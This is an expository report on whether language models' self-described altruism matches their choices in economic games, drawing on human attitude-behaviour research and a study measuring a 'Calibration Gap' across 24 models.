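# What Language Models Say About Cooperating and How They Play

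## What is being compared

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. When asked whether it values helping others, such a model usually says that it does. Researchers can also give the model a choice in which helping someone means giving something up, and record what it picks. A growing number of studies compare these answers with these choices. A model's self-description is easy to collect, and it would be useful to know how well it predicts what the model does when it bargains on someone's behalf or shares a budget with other programs.

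What a model says about cooperating can differ from how it plays. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) gave an altruism questionnaire to the model Mistral NeMo, whose ratings came to 78.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. The model then had to choose between an option that favored itself and one that favored another person, such as splitting $10 anonymously as $10 and $0 or as $5 and $5. It chose the option for the other person in 47.9% of trials, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

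The prompts told the model that it was advising a friend, so the 47.9% measures a kind of advice about the friend's imaginary money. The difference between the two figures may therefore not be hypocrisy. Whether they conflict depends on exactly what each one measures, and the same is true of nearly every comparison of this sort.

### Statements and choices

Economists distinguish stated preferences, what people say they value, from revealed preferences, what their choices imply they value. This distinction is too coarse for language models, because what a model "says" or "does" can mean at least five different things. Sharing 100 points with a stranger can serve as an example.

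A *self-report* is a model's answer to a question about its own attitudes or traits, usually on a rating scale. For example, a model might rate from 1 to 7 how strongly it agrees that helping others guides its responses. This answer isn't about a particular situation, so no single later act could prove it false. A *self-prediction* is a model's answer about what it would do in a particular situation, so it can be compared with what the model then does. If a model predicts that it would give a stranger 50 points and then gives 20, its prediction was off by 30 points.

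An *announcement* may use the same words as a private self-prediction ("I will give you 50"), but it goes to another player before the move. That player may act on it, so the sender has a reason to send it whether or not it is true. A move that differs from the announcement can therefore reflect deception or a change of plan, whereas one that differs from a private self-prediction looks more like plain error.

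In a *hypothetical choice*, the model reads a description and picks an option, and nothing further happens. Andric's $10 split is hypothetical because no stranger actually received the $5. A *choice that changes an outcome* has an effect outside the answer. For example, another player ends up with fewer points and responds to that, or money leaves a real account.

With people, it is usually easy to tell talking from acting, because ticking a box on a form looks nothing like handing over cash. A language model produces text in both cases. The prompts for a self-prediction and a hypothetical choice may differ by a single word ("how many points would you give?" against "how many points do you give?"). A disagreement between the two answers is a real inconsistency and worth knowing about, but it is much less than most people picture when they hear that a model says one thing and does another.

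### Four games

Most of the choices in this literature come from four games that researchers have long used to study people. The numbers below for the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game come from the prompts that Li and Shirado (2025) gave to eight models in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*.

In the dictator game, one player has 100 points and a partner has none. The first player decides how many points to give, and the partner has no say. A larger gift counts as more cooperative, and a player who cares only about their own points gives nothing. The total stays at 100 whatever the player gives, so the game measures sharing rather than cooperation in the stricter sense of working for a joint gain. Many studies, including Li and Shirado's, still classify it as a cooperation game.

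In the prisoner's dilemma, both players gain if both cooperate. Each starts with 100 points and decides, without knowing the other's decision, whether to keep them or give them to the other player, who receives double. Giving is the cooperative move.

| | Partner gives | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **You give** | 200 for you, 200 for partner | 0 for you, 300 for partner |
| **You keep** | 300 for you, 0 for partner | 100 for you, 100 for partner |

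Keeping earns you 300 points instead of 200 if your partner gives, and 100 instead of 0 if your partner keeps. Either way, you are 100 points better off keeping. Your partner can reason the same way, and if you both do, you get 100 each when you could have had 200 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) states the general condition as an ordering of four payoffs, T > R > P > S: the temptation of keeping while the other gives (here 300), the reward for mutual cooperation (200), the punishment for mutual defection (100) and the "sucker" payoff for giving alone (0). Any game with this ordering is a prisoner's dilemma.

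A *social dilemma* is a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate. The public goods game is a social dilemma for a group. Four players start with 100 points each and choose whether to cooperate by putting them into a common project. Contributions double, and all four players share the result equally, including anyone who put in nothing. A contribution of 100 therefore becomes 200 and brings 50 to each player, so the contributor loses 50 no matter what the others do. Each player finishes with 200 if all four contribute and with 100 if nobody does. If only three contribute, they finish with 150 each and the free rider finishes with 250.

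Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced the trust game, also called the investment game, in 1995. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* summarizes their experiment. Both players start with $10. The first chooses how much to pass to the second, who receives three times that amount and then decides how much to send back. If the first player passes all $10, the second holds $40, and a return of $20 leaves both with $20, twice what they started with. A purely selfish second player would return nothing, and a first player who foresaw this would pass nothing.

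Of the 32 first players in that experiment, 30 passed some money, and the average was $5.16. Passing and returning money both count as cooperative, but they are evidence of different things. A selfish first player can still pass all $10 if they expect more than $10 back, so passing can reflect a prediction about the other player as well as goodwill. The second player has nothing left to predict when deciding how much to return. The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game have a milder version of this problem. Some players cooperate only if they think the others will too, so their refusal may reflect low expectations of the others more than a lack of generosity.

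### What an incentive could be for a model

Economists call an experiment *incentivized* when participants' choices affect what they earn. In *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017) ran the prisoner's dilemma with 1,079 Norwegians. The payoffs were 800 kroner each if both players cooperated and 400 each if both defected. If only one cooperated, the defector got 1,200 and the cooperator got nothing. These payoffs are four times those in the table above. The researchers drew eight participants at random and paid them according to their decisions. Each participant had less than a one in a hundred chance of being paid, but everyone knew that some decisions would count for money, and anyone who cooperated would earn 400 kroner less, if drawn, than by defecting.

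Researchers pay participants so that giving a generous answer costs the participant money. *Experimental methods revisiting*, an essay on method in experimental economics, disputes that this always gives a cleaner measurement. It argues that participants arrive with their own motives and that payment adds another, which it expects will sometimes distort the tendency the researcher wants to observe.

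A language model has no use for kroner, so the most common substitute for payment is a number in the prompt. Li and Shirado told their models that they had 100 points and would "earn" whatever they kept, though the points could not be used for anything afterwards. The evidence on whether such numbers affect a model's choices is mixed. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), removing the payment scheme from the prompt lowered a GPT model's score for consistent choices about risk by only 0.004, on an index where 1 means perfect consistency. But multiplying the stakes by 10, 100 and 1,000 made the choices of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, substantially less consistent. Neither result shows whether imaginary stakes make a model less generous, because both measure only consistency.

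Even if they did, there would be two possible explanations. The model might be responding to the offer of money, or it might be reproducing how people respond to money in its training text. *Artificial Effort* (2026) studies task performance rather than cooperation, but its design could help separate these explanations. Its prompts vary the offer of pay for each correct answer independently of a request to behave as a human would, and a neutral prompt with neither serves as the control.

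A researcher can also tell the model to earn as many points as possible. The points then matter in the sense that they measure the model's success at its task. But a model that keeps everything under that instruction has done as it was told, so we learn very little about what it would do otherwise. Li and Shirado set no such goal, and tell the model in their prompts that the preferable strategy is uncertain.

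Finally, the choice can affect something beyond the model's own answer. In a repeated version of the public goods game, Li and Shirado put four models in a group for ten rounds, and each model's decision changed the others' earnings and the report they read before the next round. This effect on other agents is real, but it is small and stays inside the game. A payment to an actual charity would affect the world outside it. In both cases the choice affects others, but it remains unclear whether the model itself gives anything up. The usual definition of cooperation requires the cooperator to give something up, and this is the hardest part for models to satisfy.

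### Which model, under which prompt

To make a chatbot, developers first train a model to continue text. The result is called a *base model*. Given a question, a base model may answer it or add more questions, because both are plausible continuations. *Alignment training* then makes the model follow instructions and behave as its developer wants, often by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Li and Shirado suggest, but did not test, that this stage pushes models toward cooperative choices because it favors responses people like. If they are right, the same training could plausibly also make models describe themselves as more generous, though the two effects might differ in size.

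How a model plays also depends on the prompt. A *persona prompt* tells the model what kind of character or decision maker to be. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small alignment-trained model from Meta, played the dictator game with 100 units of money. On average it gave away 46.4% with no persona, 49.1% as a "generous" decision maker, and 22.1% as a "selfish" one, although the two persona prompts differed by only that word. People give about 28% on average. The model's play without a persona was therefore already close to its play with the generous one.

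This makes it awkward to speak of how generous "the model" is. In the minimal sense, a disposition is what a thing would do under certain conditions. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Philosophers dispute whether this is enough, but even the simple version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out, requires anyone who ascribes a disposition to name the conditions. In Li and Shirado's experiments, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, contributed in 96 of 100 runs of the public goods game when it answered directly, but in only 33% of runs when it had to write out fifteen steps of reasoning first.

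A *cooperative disposition* is a stable tendency to give up something of one's own for joint or others' benefit, across a stated range of situations. Reigstad and colleagues describe something similar in people, a "general behavioral disposition to pay costs to benefit others". Neither one choice in one game nor a questionnaire alone can establish such a disposition.

### Level and rank

Researchers can compare several models' statements with their choices in two ways that are easy to confuse. The *level gap* is the average statement minus the average choice. *Rank agreement* is the extent to which models that state more cooperation also cooperate more. Researchers usually measure it with a correlation, which runs from +1 (the two rise together in a straight line) through 0 to −1 (one falls as the other rises).

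Imagine three models that say they would give 80, 70 and 60 points, and two different ways the choices might turn out.

| | Says | Gives, case 1 | Gives, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Model B | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Model C | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| Average | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Level gap | | 20 | 0 |
| Correlation with statements | | +1 | −1 |

In case 1 every model overstates its generosity by 20 points, but the statements still rank the models correctly, and anyone who knows about the overstatement can subtract 20 to predict each choice exactly. In case 2 the average statement equals the average choice, but the model with the most generous statement makes the least generous choice. The gap and the correlation can give opposite results because a correlation depends only on how each model differs from the average. Subtracting 20 points from every choice increases the gap by 20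 and leaves the correlation unchanged.

So a finding that models overstate their altruism does not show that their statements are uninformative, and a finding of no average gap does not show that they are accurate. (Three models are enough for an illustration but not for a study: with so few, a correlation near +1 or −1 turns up easily by chance.)

The level gap also makes sense only if both numbers are in the same units. Self-predictions already are, since one can subtract points given from points predicted, but self-reports must first be converted. Mistral NeMo's 78.5% began as an average rating of about 5.7 out of 7, which Andric rescaled by subtracting 1 and dividing by 6. A rating 78.5% of the way up the scale need not correspond to choosing the helpful option in 78.5% of trials. Andric's scenarios included a choice between keeping all of $100 and donating all of it. If the alternative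 had been to donate $5, the model might well have chosen it more often, and the gap would have shrunk with no change in the model.

Rank agreement avoids this problem because stretching or shifting either scale leaves a correlation unchanged. But it requires models that really differ from one another. If nearly all of them rate themselves about the same, small accidents of wording can determine their order, and a low correlation may reflect the questionnaire more than the models.

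## Attitudes and actions in people

Since the 1930s, psychologists have compared what people say with what they do. Language model researchers borrow many of their methods from this work, including a few that psychologists later found misleading. The human studies also show roughly how much people's words and choices ordinarily differ. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell whether the gap between a model's words and choices is large.

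### From LaPiere to Kraus

The best-known study in this tradition was about prejudice. In 1931, the Stanford sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the United States with two Chinese students (Fetter-Vorm, *Attitudes vs. Actions*, 2017). Prejudice against Chinese people was common and open, and LaPiere expected many hotels and restaurants to turn the couple away, but only one of the 251 places they visited did. Six months later, he wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Owners or staff at 128 of them replied, and 118 (92%) said no.

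LaPiere's 1934 report has serious flaws as a comparison of attitudes with actions. Almost half of the places never answered. The person who opened the letter may not have been the clerk who had received the guests. The letter asked about a whole group of people, whereas the clerk had met one polite, well-dressed couple with a white professor. But LaPiere also wrote to places the travelers had not visited, and their answers were much the same, so the visits had probably not shaped the replies.

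LaPiere's figures show a level gap, but they can't be used to measure rank agreement, because 250 of the 251 places behaved alike and left almost no variation in conduct to predict. The owners behaved better than they said they would, which is the opposite of what later researchers found for generosity. Refusing by letter had no downside for them and may well have been the respectable answer for a white hotel owner at the time, while refusing at the front desk meant an awkward scene.

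*Attitudes versus actions* (Dockery and Bedeian, 1989) argues that textbooks misread LaPiere's study when they present it, as they usually do, as evidence that people don't act on their attitudes. LaPiere understood an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, so the discrepancy was between that tendency and what a questionnaire measures. On this reading, the owners' actions matched their attitudes, and the letter was a poor measure of those attitudes.

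In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed studies of attitudes and behavior and reported that correlations between the two were rarely above 0.30 and often close to zero. At a correlation of 0.30, the attitude accounts for only 9% of the variation in behavior (the square of 0.30). In one early study, in 1937, Stephen Corey asked 67 students what they thought of cheating and then let them mark their own tests, which he had already marked in secret. The students' opinions had almost no correlation with how much they cheated.

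Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein replied in 1977 that researchers had often correlated attitudes and acts that nobody should expect to be related. They pointed out that every act has four elements: an action, a target, a context and a time. Someone might give 50 points (the action) to an anonymous partner (the target) in a laboratory game (the context) this afternoon (the time). The question "Are you a generous person?" specifies almost none of these. Ajzen and Fishbein argued that an attitude predicts an act when the question and the act match on these elements, and they found that the stronger correlations in earlier work came mostly from studies where the two matched well.

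In a 1979 study, Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard asked 244 women increasingly specific questions and then recorded whether each woman used birth control pills over the next two years.

| Attitude toward | Correlation with use of the pill |
|---|---|
| Birth control | 0.08 |
| Birth control pills | 0.32 |
| Using birth control pills | 0.53 |
| Using birth control pills in the next two years | 0.57 |

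A question as precise as one about using the pill in the next two years comes close to asking a woman for her plan, and her answer tells us little about anything else she might do. A researcher who wants to keep the general question can measure a broader range of behavior instead. Russell Weigel and Lee Newman did this in 1976, when they gave residents of a New England town several chances over some months to sign petitions, pick up litter and recycle. Scores on a questionnaire about the environment had an average correlation of about 0.3 with single acts, and a correlation of 0.62 with a combined score for all the acts.

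In a 1995 meta-analysis of 88 studies, Stephen Kraus found an average correlation of 0.38 between attitude and behavior. That is higher than Wicker's review suggested, though still modest. The studies covered many kinds of behavior, so 0.38 isn't an estimate for cooperation in particular.

### Trust questions and trust games

For decades, social scientists have asked people in surveys, "Generally speaking, would you say that most people can be trusted?" In *Measuring Trust*, Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (2000) asked 258 Harvard undergraduates this and many other questions. Three to four weeks later, 196 of the students played a version of the trust game for money. The first player (the sender) had $15, and the researchers doubled whatever the sender gave to the second player (the recipient).

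Students who agreed that most people can be trusted sent 22 cents more than students who thought you can't be too careful. The standard error was about a dollar, so this difference is indistinguishable from zero. Ten of the twelve attitude measures in the survey did not predict how much students sent. The two that did were both about strangers. Students who disagreed that "you can't trust strangers anymore" sent $2.21 more on average than students who agreed.

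Glaeser and colleagues acknowledge that, with twelve measures, one or two will sometimes seem predictive by chance. To check for this, they separated pairs of strangers from pairs of friends and found that the questions about strangers predicted only what students sent to strangers, as Ajzen and Fishbein's principle implies. Questions about past conduct were also better predictors than questions about opinions. An index of how often students lent money, lent their belongings and left their door unlocked correlated at 0.22 with the amount sent.

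The weakness came partly from the game. The original experiment tripled the money, but Glaeser and colleagues only doubled it because they feared that too many senders would pass everything. Even so, 71% sent the full $15. A question can't predict much about differences between people when most of them do the same thing, and LaPiere's study had a more severe version of this problem.

The recipients' behavior is better evidence about cooperation, because recipients don't have to predict what anyone else will do and they give up any money they return. The survey did predict how much they returned, though oddly it did so through questions about other people. An index of three such questions (whether others can be trusted, are fair and are helpful) had a correlation of 0.34 with the amount returned. Students' reports of their own trustworthiness did not predict the amount, and the estimate was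 slightly negative. Glaeser and colleagues suggest that people judge others partly by themselves, so a trustworthy person tends to think well of strangers. They add that students who admit to being untrustworthy may just be more candid.

The researchers also let half of the recipients promise, before the sender moved, to return at least as much as the sender passed. All but one of the 47 who had the chance did so. In this group, 68% returned exactly what the sender had passed, compared with 48% where no promise was possible. The promise moved both stingy and generous recipients toward returning that exact amount, so the average share returned was about the same in both groups.

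Weber, McEvily and Radzevick note that only a few trust researchers have measured both attitudes and behavior in the same people, and that those who did generally found little relationship between the two.

### Personality and prosocial behavior

*Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) gives broader evidence on how informative self-reports are than a single experiment with Harvard students can. It combined 770 studies that related 51 personality traits to choices in six games, including the dictator game, the trust game, the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. After correction for measurement error, the correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.26.

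Social value orientation, the weight someone gives to another person's outcome when dividing things up, was at the top of that range at 0.26. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to divide imaginary sums between themselves and someone else. Thielmann and colleagues warn that this is so similar to a dictator game that some of the 0.26 probably comes from the similarity of the tasks. Proneness to guilt came next at 0.22, followed by honesty-humility, which covers fairness and unwillingness to exploit others, at 0.20.

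Traits that sound closest to cooperation predicted behavior no better. Altruism scores correlated at 0.14 with both giving in the dictator game and cooperation in social dilemmas, accounting for about 2% of the variation in each. Agreeableness, as defined in the most widely used model of personality, correlated at 0.16 with giving and 0.07 with cooperation.

The same trait could also matter in one game and not in another. Honesty-humility had a correlation of 0.26 with giving in the dictator game, but only 0.02 with the second player's decision in the ultimatum game, where that player may reject an offer and leave both players with nothing. Thielmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the dictator's chance to exploit someone, which makes unwillingness to exploit matter. The second player in the ultimatum game can only accept an offer or retaliate against it. No trait in the meta-analysis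 reached a correlation of 0.10 in every game, so even among people, no questionnaire score seems to predict cooperation in general.

Armin Falk and colleagues built a new questionnaire rather than testing an existing one. They gave 409 students at the University of Bonn a large pool of survey questions and a set of paid choices, then kept the questions that best predicted the choices. They kept two questions for altruism. One asks how willing the person is to give to good causes without expecting anything in return, and the other asks how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros the person would donate.

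The question about the 1,000 euros is nearly a dictator game with imaginary money, so it is no surprise that it predicts choices with real money. It still has practical value, because a survey can put it to thousands of people at very little cost. But its success supports a narrower conclusion than "self-reports of altruism are valid". It shows that a description of a choice can stand in for a similar choice. (Picking questions by how well they fit one group of students also makes them look somewhat better than they will turn out to be with new people.)

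### Predicting one's own generosity

Most of the studies above correlate a trait with a choice, so they measure rank agreement. Self-predictions can also show the level gap. *Feeling "holier than thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) starts from the familiar finding that people think they are more likely than their peers to act generously. Most people can't be more generous than their typical peer, so people must be either too cynical about others or too flattering about themselves.

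Epley and Dunning asked students to predict their own behavior and that of their peers, then compared the predictions with what students actually did. One study used a campus charity drive where students could buy a daffodil to support cancer research. Another used a prisoner's dilemma. A third asked how much of a $5 payment students would give to charity.

| | Prediction for self | Prediction for peers | What students did |
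|---|---|---|---|
| Buy at least one daffodil | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Give to charity out of $5 | $2.44 | $1.83 | $1.53 |

The students' predictions for their peers were a little too generous every time, but they were far closer than their predictions for themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, they were off by 3 percentage points for peers and 23 for themselves. They judged other people about right but wrongly believed that they themselves were exceptions.

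Epley and Dunning traced part of the difference to how people use information about what others do. Students who learned how much several other participants had actually donated adjusted their predictions for their peers but hardly changed their predictions for themselves. People predict a stranger's behavior from what most people do, but they seem to predict their own from their intentions and their idea of what kind of person they are. Those intentions may be sincere, but they don't account for how tempting it is to keep $5 once they have it. In a later article in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, Dunning concludes that people are better psychologists of others than of themselves.

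The averages in the table don't show whether the students who predicted more generosity were also more generous. Epley and Dunning took up this question in 2006, in studies that included voting. People's predictions about themselves were again more inflated than other people's predictions about them. But the self-predictions better distinguished those who would act from those who would not, so people do know something about themselves that others don't.

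### Why words and choices come apart

Mismatched questions explain much of the disagreement. A second cause is *social desirability bias*, the tendency to give answers that make the speaker look good. In a 1953 study by Allen Edwards, one group rated how desirable each of 140 self-descriptions was, and another group marked which were true of themselves. The more desirable a description was, the more people said it was true of them, with a correlation of 0.87.

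In 1960 Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe turned this into a test of 33 statements. Each describes either admirable behavior that hardly anyone always manages, such as "I never hesitate to go out of my way to help someone in trouble," or a fault that nearly everyone has. A person who claims many of the virtues and denies most of the faults is probably describing an ideal. Delroy Paulhus later distinguished two things that the score combines: managing the impression one makes on others, and holding an honest but inflated view of oneself. Epley and Dunning's students could have been doing either, but their failure to learn from other people's donations looks more like an error of judgment than showing off.

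Social desirability bias would not affect rank agreement if everyone exaggerated by the same amount, but some people exaggerate more than others. A modest, generous person and a boastful, selfish one can therefore give themselves the same rating, so the questionnaire's ranking partly reflects candor. This would explain why Harvard students' ratings of their own trustworthiness were useless while their opinions of strangers, whom they had little reason to flatter, were informative.

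Another suspected cause is that people can say they would donate without spending any money. There is surprisingly little evidence that this lowers rank agreement. Thielmann and colleagues could compare hypothetical with paid games for 28 traits, and for 25 of them the correlation with behavior did not differ significantly. The exceptions were Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, which predicted selfish choices better when the money was imaginary. A hypothetical game therefore seems to rank people about as well as a paid one.

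People may be less generous with real money than with imaginary money. One experiment suggests that how much they give depends on how costly giving feels. In *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) let students give part of €5 in real money to a charity. Students who had received the money as a gift from the experimenters gave €2.24 on average, while those who had earned it by typing strings of characters into a computer gave €1.34.

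The remaining cause is noise in the games themselves. Junhua Dang, Kevin King and Michael Inzlicht argued in 2020 that self-reports and behavioral tasks correlate weakly in many areas of psychology, partly because the tasks are unreliable. *Reliability* is the extent to which a measure ranks people the same way when it is repeated. Experimenters like tasks in which nearly everyone reacts the same way, because effects then show up clearly, but such tasks are bad at telling people apart. The three also stress that people answer questionnaires about how they usually behave, while a task records one performance under particular conditions. Much of their evidence comes from tasks of self-control rather than cooperation, so how well the argument applies to games needs checking.

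A standard formula says how much noise weakens a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the game)

Thielmann and colleagues report that when people play the same game twice, the results have a reliability of about 0.70 to 0.80. If we take 0.75 for the game and assume 0.80 for a questionnaire, the square root of their product is about 0.77, so a true correlation of 0.30 would be observed as 0.23. This reduction is noticeable but far too small to make a strong relationship look weak.

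The loss is greater when someone uses a single game to measure cooperativeness in general. Thielmann and colleagues estimate the correlation between one game and another at only about 0.40. If each game reflects the same general tendency equally well, along with influences peculiar to that game, then any single game correlates at 0.63 with the tendency (the square root of 0.40), and an average over four games correlates at 0.85. A questionnaire that correlated at 0.50 with the tendency would correlate at 0.32 with one game and at 0.43 with the average of four. These figures are simplified, since the games differ in what they require of a player, but they show why a single dictator game is a poor test of whether someone's self-description is true.

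In *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*, Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2020) had people play several rounds of three social dilemmas with varying payoffs and related the combined scores to reports of donating, commuting and environmental behavior. They attribute the weak relationships in earlier work at least partly to researchers usually measuring one choice at a time.

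### Games and behavior outside the laboratory

So far this report has judged statements by how well they match behavior in games. That is fair only if games measure how people behave when there is no experimenter. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, ran one of the most thorough tests of this. Their 363 participants were due to come to a laboratory in London on three days of the same week. On the first day, participants filled in a questionnaire about how often they had done things such as giving to charity and helping strangers. On the second, they played dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games for money. On the third, they did an unrelated task and collected £30 in notes and small coins.

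As each participant left the laboratory, a research assistant approached with a request. Some participants met a man who needed help with two bulky boxes, and 88% helped. Others met a man whose phone had run out of battery, and 70% lent him theirs. The rest met someone collecting money, and 58% gave to a children's charity, 33% to an environmental charity and 50% to the laboratory's own research. The participants had no reason to think this was part of the experiment.

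Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez then calculated 48 correlations between choices in the games and behavior outside them. Only one was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three that chance alone would produce at the usual threshold. Game decisions matched the questionnaire about past behavior only slightly better. Three of the eight correlated significantly with it, none above 0.2. Yet the game decisions were often related to one another, so people were consistent to some degree within the games.

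The "one in 48" result is good evidence against a strong link between games and everyday helping, but weak evidence against a modest one, because the samples were small. Each participant faced only one request, which left between 44 and 73 people per situation, and some of the game decisions came from only half of the sample. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so the experiment would usually have missed a true correlation of 0.15 or 0.20.

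Earlier studies suggest that the link is modest. The published version, *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019), adds a meta-analysis of previous comparisons between games and behavior in the field. Wang and Navarro-Martinez report that 39.7% of the correlations in it were significant and that the average correlation was 0.14. Games therefore predict acts of kindness outside the laboratory about as well as altruism questionnaires predict choices in games.

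Wang and Navarro-Martinez suspected that the problem was a mismatch like the one Ajzen and Fishbein had described, but with a game in place of the questionnaire. They had students play one or two of four versions of the dictator game and, some days later, arranged for each student to walk past a woman collecting for charity with a bucket. Each version of the game resembled that encounter more closely than the one before.

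| Version of the game | Correlation with the later donation |
|---|---|
| Share €5 with another student | 0.21 |
| Share €5 with a charity | about 0.18 |
| Share €5 with a charity after earning the money | about 0.58 |
| The same, but put coins into a collector's bucket | 0.65 |

A correlation of 0.65 is very high for two separate acts, but the last version of the game is almost the same act as the donation it predicts, and it predicted nothing else so accurately. When the researchers later emailed the same students about volunteering, the more realistic games were no better than the plain one at predicting who took an interest. As with the questions about birth control, a closer match improved the prediction of one act but helped little in predicting others.

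In a separate paper, *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error* (2023), Wang and Navarro-Martinez recorded people's everyday kind acts for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. Behavior in the games correlated weakly with any single act, but substantially more strongly with many acts added together. This suggests that the games capture some general tendency, and that behavior on a single occasion is too erratic to reveal it.

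Researchers also have no settled view of what the games ought to predict. In *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals that used such games. In 34 of them, the researchers named real-world settings to which the games should apply. There were 46 settings in all, from tipping and household bargaining to taxation and military action. With a list that long, researchers can explain nearly any correlation they find, and if they find none, they can reply that the game was never about that setting. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla call the question of external validity "largely unresolved".

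### What to expect of any speaker

If a language model behaved like Epley and Dunning's students, it would predict that it cooperates in 84% of prisoner's dilemmas and do so in 61%. A gap of that size is ordinary among people. A rank correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between people's self-descriptions and their play in one game is also normal, and a value near zero may only mean that the question was vague or that most players chose alike. Agreement should be better when the question describes the choice in detail or when the researcher averages over several different games.

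Some of this should be easier with models, because a researcher can run the same model through the same game hundreds of times and average out most of the noise in its individual choices. But repeating one game doesn't show how the model would act in others, so a thousand dictator games would still be a narrow basis for calling it generous.

The pattern seen in people may carry over to models more readily than its causes. LaPiere's hotel owners had neighbors to consider, and the people who took Crowne and Marlowe's test had reputations to protect. A model could give equally flattering answers because it learned from text in which people describe themselves kindly, or because alignment training rewarded such answers. Those explanations need their own evidence. Researchers can easily borrow one method from the human studies, which is to ask about others as well. Students were nearly right about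 their peers but wrong about themselves, so it is informative to ask a model the same question about AI systems in general and see whether the answer changes.

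## Altruism questionnaires and forced choices in language models

Andric's study, the source of the Mistral NeMo figures, is the most direct attempt so far to repeat with language models what psychologists did with people. In late 2025 it gave each of 24 models from nine providers a word-association task, a questionnaire and a set of choices. Andric concludes that models overstate their altruism and that their stated values do not predict their behavior. The data support the claim about overstatement in a narrow sense, but they don't show that the models' self-descriptions are uninformative.

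### The three tests

The word task adapts the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words into paired categories. Language models have no comparable reaction times, so Andric recorded whether each model sorted each of 32 words as "Self-interest" or "Other-interest". Half of the words were positive, such as "generous" and "caring", and half were negative, such as "greedy" and "cruel".

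altruism bias = share of positive words sorted under "Other-interest" + share of negative words sorted under "Self-interest" − 1

A model that sorts every word this way scores 1, and one that sorts at random scores about 0. All 24 models scored well above zero, averaging 0.87. But the list includes "selfless" and "self-serving", which belong in their categories by definition, so a high score mostly shows that a model knows what the words mean. Andric accepts that the task measures associations between meanings rather than unconscious attitudes.

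The questionnaire has 15 statements, which the model rates from 1 to 7. Five are about general attitudes, five about encouraging users to do everyday good deeds, and five about larger sacrifices. Three of the 15 describe the opposite of altruism, such as usually putting a user's convenience ahead of helping strangers. Andric subtracts the ratings of those three from 8, so that strong agreement (7) counts as 1, and then converts the average rating to a percentage as described earlier.

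For the forced choices, each model read 17 scenarios with two options each. In one, a friend has a free Saturday and can relax or help a neighbor move. In another, the friend is competing for a promotion and can share a useful insight or keep it private. The model had to answer with a single letter, and the order of the options was random. Its score is the share of answers that favored the other person. Each scenario came up three times, which should make 51 answers per model, though most of the published percentages fit a total of 48. Andric dropped a balanced third option from an earlier version because every model in the pilot chose it every time.

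### Self-reports, choices and the Calibration Gap

On average, the models rated themselves at 77.5% and chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. The difference of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.1 to 16.7) is very unlikely to be due to chance in which models Andric picked.

Andric calls this difference the Calibration Gap and proposes that developers report it routinely for each model:

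Calibration Gap = rescaled self-report − share of altruistic choices

The self-ratings of xAI's Grok 4 Fast averaged about 6.36 out of 7, which rescales to (6.36 − 1) / 6, or 89.3%. It chose the altruistic option in 56.2% of its answers, a gap of 33 points and the largest in the study. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had lower self-ratings but chose the altruistic option far more often.

| Model | Self-report | Altruistic choices | Calibration Gap |
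|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.7% | 85.4% | −4.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 70.8% | +2.1 |
| Mistral Large | 92.2% | 72.9% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.2% | 62.5% | −17.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 89.3% | 56.2% | +33.0 |
| Mistral NeMo | 78.5% | 47.9% | +30.6 |

The table includes the highest and lowest scores on both measures. Andric counts a model as well calibrated if its gap is within 5 points of zero, and as severely miscalibrated if it is more than 15 points away. By the 5-point standard, 18 of the 24 models were overconfident, five were well calibrated and one (Llama 3.1 8B) was underconfident. "Overconfident" here is shorthand for a mismatch between two scores, and Andric says it implies no belief or intent.

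### Where the zero falls

Ratings and choices are in different units, so the size of the gap depends on how demanding the scenarios are. If milder scenarios had led every model to choose the altruistic option 11.9 points more often, the average gap would be zero. Nine models would count as overconfident instead of 18, and eight as underconfident instead of one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of three models that Andric places in the ideal group, would have a gap of −16.6 and count as severely miscalibrated, even though its self-report would be the same and its choices more altruistic.

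The 5-point threshold is also too fine for a test with 17 scenarios, because changing one answer moves a model's score by about 6 points.

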